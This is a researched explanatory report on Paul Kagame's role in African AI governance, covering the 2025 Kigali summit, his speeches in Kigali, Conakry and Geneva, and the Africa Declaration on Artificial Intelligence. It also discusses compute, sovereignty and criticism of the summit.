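# Paul Kagame on African AI governance and the 2025 Kigali summit

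## Kagame, Rwanda and the April 2025 summit in Kigali

Paul Kagame has been president of Rwanda since 2000. He also chairs the board of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states (42 by November 2025) that promotes digital policy with companies and international bodies. In both roles he has argued that Africa should have a larger part in developing and governing artificial intelligence. On 3 April 2025 he opened the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, and the next day ministers and officials there signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Since July 2026 he has co-chaired the AI for Good Global Commission, a body under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology.

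Kagame's continental role predates his work on AI. He led the reform of the African Union's institutions from 2016 until February 2024, when, according to the African Union, Kenya's President William Ruto took over. Admirers credit him with rebuilding a safe, orderly and fast-growing country after the 1994 genocide. Human rights groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International describe a government that jails and intimidates its critics and pursues some of them abroad.

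### AI sovereignty and compute

Two terms recur in the African debate, compute and AI sovereignty. Compute is the processing hardware, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems. AI sovereignty is a country's or region's control over the data, compute, skills and rules on which its use of AI depends. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides the idea slightly differently, into data, compute, models and norms, and treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on how a state spends its money, builds its institutions and deals with other countries.

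Africa has very little compute. The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, puts the continent's share of world data-centre capacity at 0.6%, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push*. That is 360 megawatts in operation, with another 238 under construction. Roughly 18% of the world's people live in Africa, while the United States alone hosts close to 45% of capacity, according to Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026). Africa's share of AI computing may be smaller still, at roughly 0.2% by an estimate in The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap* (2026). The association projects that even if companies finish every project they have announced in Africa, the continent will only hold its share of data-centre capacity, because the largest cloud companies are expanding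 faster elsewhere.

Most of Africa's existing data centres are in South Africa, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya. African companies and researchers have therefore rented computing power from data centres in Europe or the United States. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) explains that this slows their services, raises their costs and leaves it unclear whose law governs the data. Unreliable electricity makes it difficult to build more data centres in Africa, since blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa.

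Ownership of the data centres also matters. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) compares the expansion of American and Chinese companies to "a digital land grab" and cites Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres and Microsoft's work with the Emirati company G42. A foreign-owned data centre in Nairobi would remove the delay and perhaps some of the cost, but it would do much less for sovereignty. Governments that want both faster computing and sovereignty find that the cheapest way to get faster computing makes them more dependent on foreign companies.

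### Rwanda's own AI policy

*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, made fourteen recommendations in six areas: skills, infrastructure and compute, data, adoption by government, adoption by business, and ethical guidelines. The ministry wanted both to help Rwandan companies and researchers reach foreign cloud services at a competitive price and to have Rwanda host cloud infrastructure for the region and the continent. Its plans included land for data centres and a feasibility study for a "continental AI Hub".

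The ministry wrote the policy with the country's utilities regulator and help from the German development agency GIZ, the think tank The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR Rwanda). C4IR Rwanda, which later organised the Kigali summit, belongs to a network of 19 such centres linked to the World Economic Forum. The centre brings officials and companies together over new technologies and tests rules for them.

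The 2023 policy also called for a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry, which was to start within a year and coordinate everything else. Three years later that coordination was evidently still missing. On 8 June 2026 a Cabinet meeting chaired by Kagame approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* described as Rwanda's first institution dedicated to AI. Paula Ingabire, the minister of ICT and innovation, explained in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that several bodies worked on AI, "yet none holding a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale". She named five problems for the agency to solve, nearly all of which were on the ministry's list in 2023: slow implementation, too little usable data, too little computing infrastructure, a shortage of talent and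 a shortage of investment.

The agency takes over the duties of the ministry's AI Office, iAfrica reported. C4IR Rwanda continues to work, but only on policy and regulatory experiments, while the agency will deploy systems. When Ingabire spoke, the ministry had not yet put the agency's managers in place.

### The summit and its announcements

C4IR Rwanda and the ministry held the summit at the Kigali Convention Centre on 3 and 4 April 2025, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. The theme was Africa's "demographic dividend", the economic gain a country can make when working-age people come to outnumber children and the old. By 2035, more young Africans will enter the workforce each year than young people in the rest of the world combined, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why young people will shape Africa's AI future* (2025). The organisers therefore presented AI as a jobs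 issue. Before the event, Crystal Rugege, head of C4IR Rwanda, told The New Times that the aim was "to move beyond discussion" and obtain concrete commitments.

C4IR Rwanda's *Partnership Proposal*, a brochure for sponsors, describes an invitation-only event for 1,000 people, with seven topics including infrastructure, data and entrepreneurship. Sponsorship packages ranged from $40,000 to more than $600,000, and the benefits on offer included speaking roles.

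Attendance figures for the summit differ. The organisers' page, C4IR Rwanda's *Global AI Summit on Africa 2025* (2025), lists more than 2,000 delegates, including over 1,000 from abroad, and at least 97 nationalities. *Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), written for the UN Development Programme, gives "more than 1,000 participants", and the Ethiopian state news agency's *Global AI Summit on Africa Concludes by Launching Africa’s AI Council* (ENA, 2025) gives a similar number. Perhaps they counted different people, since the organisers' page also mentions more than 400 students and young innovators.

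Presidents Kagame and Faure Gnassingbé of Togo shared the stage at the opening session with Kenya's prime cabinet secretary Musalia Mudavadi, African Union Commission chairperson Mahmoud Ali Youssouf and ITU head Doreen Bogdan-Martin. PC Tech Magazine's *Global AI Summit* (2025) also lists Nigeria's digital minister and a French senator among the guests. Kagame told them that Africa must not play catch-up again. Bogdan-Martin said 17 of Africa's 54 countries already had an AI policy, and Mudavadi called for data centres powered by green energy, particularly geothermal.

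The largest hardware announcement came from Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of the telecoms group Econet and of Cassava Technologies. According to Sabiiti (2025) in *Global AI Summit on Africa Opens in Rwanda With Ambitious Commitments*, Masiyiwa said that more than 3,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, would reach South Africa the following month, and that another 10,000 would follow across five sites. The summit was only partly responsible for this plan. African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* reports that Cassava had announced its agreement with the American chipmaker Nvidia shortly before the summit, starting with South Africa and continuing with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. The arrangement gives Africa partial sovereignty, since an African company owns the data centres but depends on an American one for the chips and software.

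Rwanda itself gained the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. Ingabire and Trevor Mundel, the Gates Foundation's president of global health, signed a memorandum under which the foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years. C4IR Rwanda hosts the hub, which is meant to find AI tools that already work on a small scale in health care, farming and schools, and to spread them. PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda, Gates Foundation Sign MoU to Establish an AI Scaling Hub* reported that the foundation was also discussing similar hubs in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria.

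The foundation followed the pledge with a grant of nearly the full sum, committing $7,374,838 to C4IR Rwanda in November 2025 for 34 months (Gates Foundation, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2025). A month earlier, Yves Iradukunda, the minister of state for ICT, had told Rwandan senators that the AI hub's funding had more than doubled. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* put the new total at 25 billion Rwandan francs, or about $17 million at the April 2025 exchange rate. The Gates grant covers a little over 40% of that. Iradukunda expected the first applications to be operating during 2026.

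The other announcements were smaller or vaguer. The Mastercard Foundation backed Deafcantalk, a smartphone app that helps people with hearing disabilities converse, and Google's managing director for Africa talked about building datasets in African languages.

### The war in eastern Congo

The summit met while Rwanda was accused of fighting a war in the neighboring Democratic Republic of the Congo. M23, a rebel group in the east of that country, took Goma, a city of 2 million people on the Rwandan border, in January 2025 and Bukavu, the capital of South Kivu province, in mid-February. DW's *DRC conflict* (2025) described mounting pressure on Rwanda. UN experts estimated that about 4,000 Rwandan troops were supporting the rebels, according to PBS's *Congo says M23 rebels backed by Rwanda have taken a 2nd major eastern city* (2025), an Associated Press report.

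Rwanda denied supporting or arming M23. Its government insisted that it had taken mostly defensive positions to protect its borders and citizens, according to The Irish Times' *Congo’s Bukavu under threat as M23 rebels warn of advance* (February 2025).

The most detailed account of the weeks around the summit was published after it. In *Final report of the Group of Experts*, De Groof, Ndour and colleagues (2025) presented investigations up to 20 April 2025 to the UN Security Council. They concluded that the Rwandan army and M23 had captured Goma and Bukavu together, that Rwandan support "played a critical role" in the rebels' expansion, and that M23's leaders took instructions from Rwanda's government and intelligence services. Reuters' *Rwanda exercises command and control over M23 rebels, say UN experts* (2025) summarised these findings in its title. The experts acknowledged that few documents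 in this conflict offer definitive proof, and they relied heavily on eyewitnesses and on sources inside the armed groups. They also found that Congo's government kept using armed groups as proxies, including the FDLR, a Hutu force with roots among the perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, and that retreating Congolese soldiers and their allies looted, raped and killed.

Congo and Rwanda reached agreements in Washington in late 2025, but M23 then seized the city of Uvira for a time, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026). In July 2026 the Associated Press reported that UN experts had found that all parties were violating the peace terms.

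Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy researcher whom the programme lists as a panellist, thought tension over the war had kept funders and African Union staff away from Kigali. In *AI is not Africa’s savior*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) wrote of "a notable absence" of major funders of African AI, above all European and North American development agencies. Okolo also wrote that few African Union staff attended besides the Commission's chairperson and its infrastructure commissioner.

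Okolo labels this as one attendee's observation. The timing fits the explanation for the Europeans, since the European Union had imposed sanctions on both Rwandan and M23 figures by mid-March. Another possible cause for the Americans is that the Trump administration was dismantling USAID, the US aid agency, in the same weeks. Private Western money did come, as the Gates and Mastercard announcements show. Rwanda was meanwhile advertising the event in Washington. On 6 April the firm Yorktown Solutions filed the organisers' summit page with the US Justice Department as material it was distributing for the Rwanda Development Board.

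### A cure for everything?

Okolo's larger complaint was that the summit rested on the premise that AI could solve Africa's problems with government, corruption, infrastructure and even conflict. Okolo calls this technosolutionism, the belief that technology can solve social problems. At a session sponsored by Google, Sand Technologies and the African Leadership University, Okolo came across a report that called AI "the Only Way" to change sub-Saharan Africa's most important sectors. One speaker predicted that artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work, would arrive by the end of 2025. Another wanted a large language model for every African language, which Okolo considered infeasible because data and infrastructure are lacking; small models that run on a phone would serve many users better.

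The organisers' own programme lends the charge some support. It promised that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year. But a whole strand of the same programme dealt with infrastructure and barriers to adoption, and Rugege had spoken beforehand of gaps in data and skills. The Google session is the better evidence for Okolo, who pointed out that companies with products to sell have every reason to call them indispensable. (Google is also a donor to Brookings, as the essay discloses.)

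Okolo's judgement that AI was "quite far from being generally intelligent" dates from August 2025, and the technology has advanced a long way since. But the argument about priorities does not depend on that judgement, because even a very capable model is of little use to a clinic without reliable power. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, raised the same doubt with African Business, asking whether Africa could focus on AI while it still lacked basic telephone and electricity networks. Okolo is less severe, and allows that the power lines, internet connections and schools that AI requires would be worth having even if the AI boom collapsed.

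People who spoke to African Business valued the summit for more modest reasons. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, said that no single event would solve every problem, but he thought it important that African leaders were taking over from the rich countries that had dominated such meetings. Darlington Akogo, who runs minoHealth AI Labs in Accra, saw the Cassava chips as a first step towards easing the shortage of compute. He also met venture capitalists looking for companies to back, though he said that African deals remain small and that high running costs put investors off. Chenayi Mutambasere, an economist at the Africa Centre for Economic Justice, welcomed Google's promise on language data and asked for rules that would treat African data as an economic asset, so that its value is not lost.

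Mateen, Akogo and Okolo all had places on the programme, so they were hardly neutral. Their accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Mateen and Akogo told the magazine about contacts, momentum and a shipment of processors, and neither said AI would cure anything. Okolo too called the summit "a significant milestone" for African perspectives.

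## What Kagame has said about AI, from Kigali to Geneva

Kagame gave his three main speeches on AI at the opening of the Kigali summit on 3 April 2025, at Smart Africa's Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, that November, and at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026. The texts of all three are on his official website. They are short and contain little detailed policy, but they show which problems he puts first and how those priorities changed over fifteen months.

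### Kigali: catching up

Kagame began in Kigali with the usual benefits of AI, such as higher productivity and fewer human errors, and then turned to who develops it. In the text on paulkagame.rw, he regretted that "geopolitical competition" was overshadowing the technology and observed that a few countries do most of the development. He said Africa must not be "once again playing catch-up", so it had to "adapt, cooperate and compete".

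Kagame deplored the competition and then urged Africa to join it, which seems a little inconsistent. He may have meant that African countries should cooperate with one another to compete with everyone else, which would fit what he went on to say about integration, but he did not say so explicitly.

He named three areas for investment. The first was digital infrastructure, meaning fast, reliable internet and electricity. The second was the workforce. He said Africa needs its own data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts, then corrected himself: "Actually, Africa has them." He mentioned the centres of excellence that Rwanda has set up to train more.

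Kagame's third area for investment was faster continental integration. He said entrepreneurs complain that they struggle to expand, and he put much of the blame on Africa's "regulatory fragmentation". A Rwandan company with an AI tool for reading X-rays, for example, may have to satisfy a new regulator in every country it enters, and most of those countries are small markets. Common rules would let it do the legal work once. Kagame also thought integration would help African countries raise money together. This part of the speech was the most specific and the closest to his earlier work on reforming the African Union. Integration is also the hardest area to advance through investment, because dozens of governments would have to agree on rules and then change their own laws.

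In his Kigali speech, Kagame did not discuss compute or mention processors or data centres. His advice was to "go back to the drawing board" and lay a strong foundation for connectivity. Darlington Akogo, the Ghanaian founder who attended the summit, told African Business that "the computing issue was identified as the biggest challenge for Africa".

### Does electricity have to come before AI?

Menzi Ndhlovu, the Signal Risk analyst, told African Business that Africa must solve its "developmental and basic infrastructure problems" before it talks about AI.

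People at the summit had similar worries. On the second day, a panel that included Veronica Nduva, secretary general of the East African Community, discussed barriers to adoption. The New Times reported warnings there that AI would remain a privilege of the few unless governments dealt with infrastructure and affordability. Natalie Jabangwe runs timbuktoo, an African innovation initiative hosted in Rwanda. At a discussion reported by the UN's Economic Commission for Africa, she asked whether the continent had the infrastructure to benefit from AI and answered, "No, not really."

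Kagame already concedes most of this in his first priority. He told the summit that without dependable internet and power "artificial intelligence cannot be deployed". He and Ndhlovu differ over timing. Ndhlovu wants the basic networks finished before governments take up AI at all, while Kagame wants to build the networks, train people and harmonise laws at the same time. Kagame has the stronger argument on timing, because training an engineer or negotiating common rules takes years and uses very little electricity. A country that waited for a complete grid would still have years of that work ahead.

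His answer is weaker on money. Kagame gave no figures and no rule for choosing when a finance minister can pay for a rural power line or a data centre but not both.

### AI in politics

Near the end of the Kigali speech, Kagame warned that it would be dangerous to involve AI "too much in our politics". He said some good might come of it, "but I think we might also have terrible things happening to us". He probably improvised this passage, since it follows what sounds like the planned ending and refers back to earlier speakers. He gave no example, but he could have been thinking of propaganda, officials who leave decisions to machines, or rivalry between the powers that make AI.

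Rwanda had recent experience of the first. In June 2024, *Old Despots, New Tricks*, by Wack, Linvill and Warren (2024) of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, described what its subtitle calls an "AI-Empowered Pro-Kagame/RPF Coordinated Influence Network on X". (The RPF, or Rwandan Patriotic Front, is Kagame's party.) According to an article by Morgan Wack carried by allAfrica (2024), the team found at least 464 accounts, many active since January 2024, which had produced more than 650,000 messages. The accounts drew attention by flooding online discussion of "Rwanda Classified", a series of reports by a group of news organisations on subjects including the suspicious death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali. Several then moved on to hashtags for Kagame's campaign in the presidential election of 15 July 2024.

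This network's operators had ChatGPT write many versions of the same message, so their accounts rarely posted identical text, which was usually how older networks of this kind were detected. Varying the text makes coordination harder to spot, but some posts accidentally included the instructions given to ChatGPT, which helped the researchers connect the accounts.

Wack did not establish who ran the accounts. He wrote about methods used to "maintain power", so he seems to have suspected people close to the government, but matching topics and posting patterns can show that accounts work together without showing who directs them. OpenAI followed up the Clemson lead and banned a set of ChatGPT accounts. Its *Rwandan election content* (2024) linked the activity to individuals in Rwanda and named no party or government body.

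OpenAI also doubted that the campaign had reached many people. Some accounts posted hundreds of times an hour, yet no post the company found had as many as ten replies, likes or shares. The campaign's hashtags sometimes entered Rwanda's top ten on X, though other people were using them too.

There is no evidence here that Kagame ordered the campaign or knew about it. But it was conducted on his behalf less than a year before he warned about AI in politics, and he did not mention it in Kigali. Forbidden Stories, the journalists' network that led "Rwanda Classified", later found at least one of the accounts still active, posting AI-generated pictures of the South African and Congolese presidents above piles of minerals.

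### Conakry: "fear of the unknown"

By November 2025 Kagame was more impatient with doubts about AI. In Conakry he repeated almost word for word his Kigali remark about uncertainty over privacy and safety, and added the future of work. In Kigali he had followed the remark with an appeal to use technology responsibly. This time, according to the text on paulkagame.rw, he called part of the uncertainty "completely unjustified" and attributed the rest to "fear of the unknown".

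Taken literally, that leaves little room for justified worry. Kagame did not say which concerns he thought baseless. Science and technology "are not here to replace anyone", he told the audience, and people have "almost always" been better off for technological progress. That may be true of most technologies over a long enough period, but it would not help a call-centre worker in Kigali who loses a job next year. Privacy is a different kind of problem from unemployment, since a government can cause or prevent privacy violations by deciding what data to collect.

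His one new point about using AI was that success would depend on "which problems we choose to apply it to" as well as on speed, and that problems particular to Africa would bring the largest gains. This is more careful than a call to catch up, because it gives a government a reason to turn down some projects.

Kagame also said that AI should contribute 5% to Rwanda's GDP, without giving a year or a source. Such forecasts deserve caution. In its report on the Kigali speech, The New Times cited a Google projection of $30 billion for sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, and another estimate that AI would raise Africa's annual GDP by 3%, to $2.9 trillion. The summit's organisers had given $2.9 trillion as the amount AI would add.

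In Conakry, Kagame covered the three priorities in a single sentence about an "investment deficit in digital infrastructure, skills, and regulatory frameworks". Regulation had replaced integration, and he no longer mentioned the difficulty of doing business across borders.

### Geneva: "now, we have to pivot"

Kagame again named three priorities in Geneva, this time before an international audience. Infrastructure still came first, but in the text on paulkagame.rw he listed "computational power" before connectivity and energy, which brought him into line with what Akogo had heard in Kigali. Skills again came second, and he asked that universities keep revising their courses.

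The third priority was now accountability. "A.I. governance structures should build trust and transparency, not further divide us", Kagame said. Mwasa (2026), in *Kagame Sets Out Three Priorities to Make AI Work for Everyone*, a report for the Rwandan news site KT Press, paraphrased this as "public trust". Kagame may have meant that, but "not further divide us" sounds more like a reference to trust between countries, especially since he had complained a minute earlier that geopolitical rivalry was distracting people from development. He did not say who should be accountable to whom, or what should happen to a company or ministry that misuses AI.

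His next example was Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre, which collects data from across the health system in real time and uses AI to predict disease outbreaks. He presented it as a way to make better policy. He could also have used the example to explain how Rwanda protects patients' records, but he did not mention privacy in the Geneva speech.

The larger change was in how Kagame spoke about connectivity. In Kigali he had described it as the foundation to build "right now". In Geneva he said that closing the connectivity gap had always been the top priority, "but now, we have to pivot" and invest in AI. He had co-chaired the Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body that promotes internet access, for 15 years, and was now taking on the AI for Good Global Commission. At the new commission's launch he said that the Broadband Commission had "actually delivered results", according to KT Press'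 *‘I Thought I Needed a Break’*, and that results would again depend on bringing governments and companies together.

Connectivity and energy remained on Kagame's list, so this was a change of emphasis. But Ndhlovu's objection applies more strongly to the Geneva speech than to the Kigali one, in which Kagame mostly agreed with Ndhlovu by saying that internet and power come first. To argue in Geneva that it was time to move on, Kagame needed to show that enough people were connected, and he offered no evidence of that.

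He spoke more mildly about risk than he had in Conakry. He opened with a shared commitment to make AI "safer, and more accessible", acknowledged that "there are many answers we still don't have", and did not call anyone's fears unjustified. He still reached the same conclusion, that "we must remain optimistic", and he did not name a specific danger or a measure against one.

In all three speeches, Kagame warned that Africa could be left behind. He did not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people become unable to direct or stop very capable AI systems, in any of them. He came closest in Kigali, when he improvised a remark that people should drive AI and "not allow AI to get involved or drive our politics".

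### Quotations to treat with care

Kagame may not have said the best-known line from his Kigali speech, that "Africa must not be just a market for AI but an active player". Ochieng quoted it in an article for the UN Development Programme, along with a call for strong infrastructure, training and inclusive AI, but none of the quotation is in the official text.

The quotation is most likely someone's summary that was later put in quotation marks. It follows the outline of the real speech, with infrastructure first and skills second, but has inclusive AI where Kagame spoke of continental integration. Kagame might have said something that wasn't in his script, but the official text reads more like a transcript than a draft. It seems to include his unscripted remarks, among them a loosely worded passage about politics that contains the phrase "and so on and so forth".

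The New Times printed Kagame's slogan as "adopt, cooperate, and compete", but the official text has "adapt". Adopting AI means taking up what others have made, while adapting could include changing the technology or oneself. "Adapt" is probably right, since Kagame said in Conakry that people must learn to "adapt and live with" AI.

The Geneva speech was reported less accurately. Kagame's official text reads, "In Africa, we are no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology." Umunota's *Kagame calls for Africa to become an AI creator* (2026) quotes him as saying Africa is "no longer content with simply consuming technologies built by others", perhaps because someone translated the sentence into another language and back. The Rwandan site also gave his three priorities as computing capacity, internet and electricity. All of those belong to his first priority, so the article left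 out the other two, skills and accountability. It ended with a quotation about putting a vision into practice that matches nothing in the official text.

Umunota is also the source for some of his remarks at the new commission's first meeting. Its *Kagame launches global AI commission* (2026) reports him as saying that AI must not widen existing inequalities. The wording may not be exact, but the idea is his, since he had asked in Kigali for AI that would "reduce inequality".

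### Does Kagame argue for AI sovereignty?

The words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" do not appear in any of the three official texts. Kagame talks about catching up, competing, building and deploying. He could still argue for AI sovereignty without naming it, so it is more useful to compare what he asks for with its usual parts: control over data, compute, skills and rules.

Kagame comes closest to calling for African control of AI when he says that Africa needs "its own" experts. He wants African countries to harmonise their rules, mainly to help African companies, though this would also give the countries more weight with foreign ones. In Geneva he asked for computing power to be "more readily accessible", which would not necessarily give Africans control of it. He said nothing in any of the speeches about who should own or govern African data.

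Others in Rwanda do make that argument. A KT Press article that treats AI as a question of sovereignty quoted one speaker who warned that systems trained on foreign data "may misdiagnose patients, misread markets, and misclassify crops".

Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva also told a financial technology forum in Kigali in March 2026 that Africa should not try to build "financial sovereignty on rails it does not control", KT Press reported. He was talking about payment systems and the data behind them. In *'A Market, Not a Participant'*, Whitehead (2026) reported for iAfrica that Nsengiyumva had set out three questions that September to determine whether a country takes part in the AI economy or merely serves as a market for it. The headline presents them as tests of AI sovereignty. They came in the same week that he stood in for Kagame at the UN General Assembly in New York, as allAfrica's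 *Rwanda* (2026) records, so this was hardly a dissenting view within the government.

Kagame and his prime minister, Nsengiyumva, both complain that Africa buys technology that others make. In his remark about rails, Nsengiyumva adds a condition missing from Kagame's speeches, that Africans should control the systems they depend on. Cheap processors in a foreign-owned data centre would give Kagame much of the access he asked for in Geneva, but by the standard Nsengiyumva applied to payments, Rwanda would still depend on a system that others control.

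## The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence

Crystal Rugege, the head of C4IR Rwanda, unveiled the declaration at the end of the Kigali summit. It is five pages long, including the French version, according to *A is for Africa* by the South African law firm Deneys. The signatories make seven groups of commitments, on subjects from school curricula to a $60 billion fund. The text does not name Kagame, but it covers the three priorities of his speech the day before and adds compute, which he had left out.

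### Drafting and sources

Smart Africa, C4IR Rwanda and Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, facilitated the drafting, with support from the Gates Foundation. In *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa*, Omilana (2025) called the declaration "a cumulative effort of 50 plus countries". It is unclear how much each government contributed. Kenyan media gave Qhala much of the credit, as in The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025). Kagame's position at Smart Africa links him indirectly to the drafting, but there is no evidence that he shaped the wording.

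Much of the declaration's content predates the summit. The preamble aligns it with several earlier texts, chiefly the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. That strategy has five focus areas (benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment) and fifteen areas of action. It called for a regional fund combining development, private and philanthropic money, a common instrument on cross-border data transfers, and an online platform where governments could share lessons. The Kigali signatories adopted all three ideas and specified an amount for the fund. In *Prioritizing Responsible AI in Africa*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, welcomed the declaration as a text that combines parts of the earlier strategies.

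The preamble also refers to the outcomes of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. At Bletchley Park, governments mainly discussed the dangers of the most capable models. By the Paris AI Action Summit, the emphasis had moved to access and development, as the title of its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) suggests, and the Kigali declaration is much closer to this later emphasis.

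### The seven commitments

The commitments in the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reproduced in full by AI Expo Africa, begin with talent. Signatories promise AI education for young people at all levels, university courses that teach "globally competitive AI skills", stronger PhD programmes and public training in the benefits and risks of AI. Graduates, doctorates and schools with a new curriculum can all be counted, but the text sets no baseline or target, so almost any increase would count as success. In CIO Africa's *Africa's AI Declaration's Now In The People's Hands*, Charlene Migwe and Jonathan Dooner of Caribou asked for "binding goals, shared metrics, and funding tied to workforce outcomes". Their concern was outsourcing, which employs more than a million Africans in work such as customer service. A study by Caribou and Genesis Analytics found that AI could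 automate up to 40% of those roles by 2030.

In the declaration's section on talent, the signatories also endorse an African AI Scientific Panel made up of experts from Africa and the diaspora. The panel would promote research on the risks, opportunities and economic effects of AI on the continent and build a knowledge base for policymakers. The declaration does not specify who would appoint the experts. Twenty months later, there is no public sign that the panel exists.

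The UN has a separate body with a similar name. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 people to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which will report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Minkara of the United Nations Information Center in Washington. iAfrikan's *The quiet rise of African intelligence* reported that eight of them are African. Their work may be useful to African ministries, but their mandate is global and comes from a UN resolution rather than the Kigali summit.

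The signatories commit to setting up a framework for African open datasets and open AI models. Anyone can download and use an open dataset, such as a set of crop photographs for training a system to recognise plant disease. The framework would cover health care, agriculture, education and climate, with common formats so that a system built on one country's records can read another's. A published framework and a public catalogue of datasets would be good evidence that governments had kept this commitment.

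Combining openness with sovereignty is harder. A start-up in Accra and a large developer in California can download the same open dataset, but the Californian company has far more compute to profit from it. Licences could require something in return. The signatories promise "equitable benefits" and respect for intellectual property, but they don't explain how an open dataset would deliver them.

The declaration's most physical commitment is on compute. Governments are to deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" in all regions of the continent, build regional data centres, connect them with a high-speed network and give universities, research centres and start-ups affordable access. The centres are meant to be shared, so that a country too small to fill its own could use part of a neighbour's. An inspector could check whether each region has a data centre, who owns it, and what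 a university pays for an hour of processing.

The declaration does not define "sovereign". The word could mean that a state owns the machines, that an African company owns them, or only that they are in Africa. Cassava's data centres, announced around the summit, would meet the second definition but not the first. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya would meet only the third.

The market commitment includes regional hubs to help African AI companies grow and an "Africa-first" approach to government purchasing. The signatories also want a regulatory sandbox under the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement meant to create a single African market, and a separate "AI innovation sandbox". In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a product on real users for a limited time while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. This lets the regulator learn what the product does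 before writing permanent rules for it.

"Africa-first" could be the most consequential phrase in the document, depending on its meaning. African companies would gain a large market if, for example, Rwanda's health ministry had to treat Nigerian and Rwandan bidders equally, but they would gain very little if each country merely favoured its own companies. The text does not specify which meaning applies, or whether a Nigerian product that runs on an American model counts as African. To measure progress, governments would have to publish who wins their AI contracts.

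The declaration's investment commitment is a single sentence saying that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic capital. It names no founder, manager or contributor. Some reports described this as a pledge. Backer (2025), in a commentary titled *The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that states had pledged the $60 billion. Rugege was more careful on the day, speaking of "ambitions to raise" the money, according to The New Times. Divided equally among the 52 states that signed, the sum would be more than $1.1 billion each, nearly a hundred times the $12 million or so that Senegal has promised for AI training. Governments were never going to pay all of it, but the comparison suggests how much would have to come from other sources.

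The governance commitment comes closest to Kagame's call to harmonise rules. Signatories will support national AI policies in line with the AU strategy, a platform for sharing policy toolkits, and "robust frameworks for cross-border data flows". Such a framework would set out, for example, when a Kenyan hospital may send scans to a company in Ghana for analysis and which country's law protects the patient. National policies are the easiest part to count, and the AU listed six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy in July 2024. For data, a better sign of progress would be two governments formally accepting each other's protections, because a company could then rely on them.

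Institutional cooperation, the last of the seven, consists of support for an Africa AI Council under Smart Africa's steering committee, which the African Union Commission and the ITU co-chair. The council's experts are to come from government, business, civil society and universities.

The commitments are worded more weakly towards the end of the list. On talent, data, compute and markets, the signatories "shall" develop, establish, deploy or adopt, but on governance and institutions they mostly "support", "promote" and "endorse". This is a little odd, because passing a law or recognising a neighbour's data rules costs a government far less than building a data centre. Perhaps the drafters found it easier to agree on things everyone wants than on changes to some governments' rules.

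### Legal force

The declaration is best read as a political commitment. It ends like a treaty, with "the undersigned ministers and officials, duly authorized to that effect", but it doesn't set out how it takes effect or how states become bound by it, as a treaty normally would. It also has no deadlines, cost-sharing formula, monitoring or penalties, so a government that ignores it risks only some embarrassment. Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed Africa Declaration* classes it as a "bi- or plurilateral agreement", which is accurate about the number of parties but suggests stronger obligations than the text contains.

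African states have made firmer commitments on technology than the declaration, which is not binding. The Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data is a treaty that entered into force in 2023, according to the African Union (AU). The AU's AI strategy is not binding either, but it has a timetable. Governments are to set up policies and institutions in 2025 and 2026, review progress in 2027 and begin the main projects in 2028. The AU also plans an index of how ready each country is for AI and a public dashboard of results. This makes the strategy more useful than the declaration for holding ministers to account.

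The declaration gives the Africa AI Council a "strategic role" in shaping Africa's place in the AI economy, but no power to demand a report from any government. Early summaries made the declaration sound stricter. Backer described the council as overseeing the whole programme, and CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI* also gave it the job of "oversight". Rugege hoped that participants would be "reporting on progress" when they next met, but the declaration does not require this.

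Steve Mbego of CIO Africa, whom Backer quotes, found the declaration bold and comprehensive but "very, very fluffy in parts". That seems fair, but a vague text can still be useful. A digital minister can cite it when asking the finance ministry for money, and a foundation can point to it when choosing what to fund.

### Safety, rights and national law

One guiding principle covers most of what the signatories agreed on safety and rights. Under it, safeguards "must be implemented" to prevent harm and protect privacy, transparency and explainability (the ability to give a reason for a system's output), and human dignity, rights, freedoms and the environment take priority. Later clauses add encryption, cybersecurity and consumer protection.

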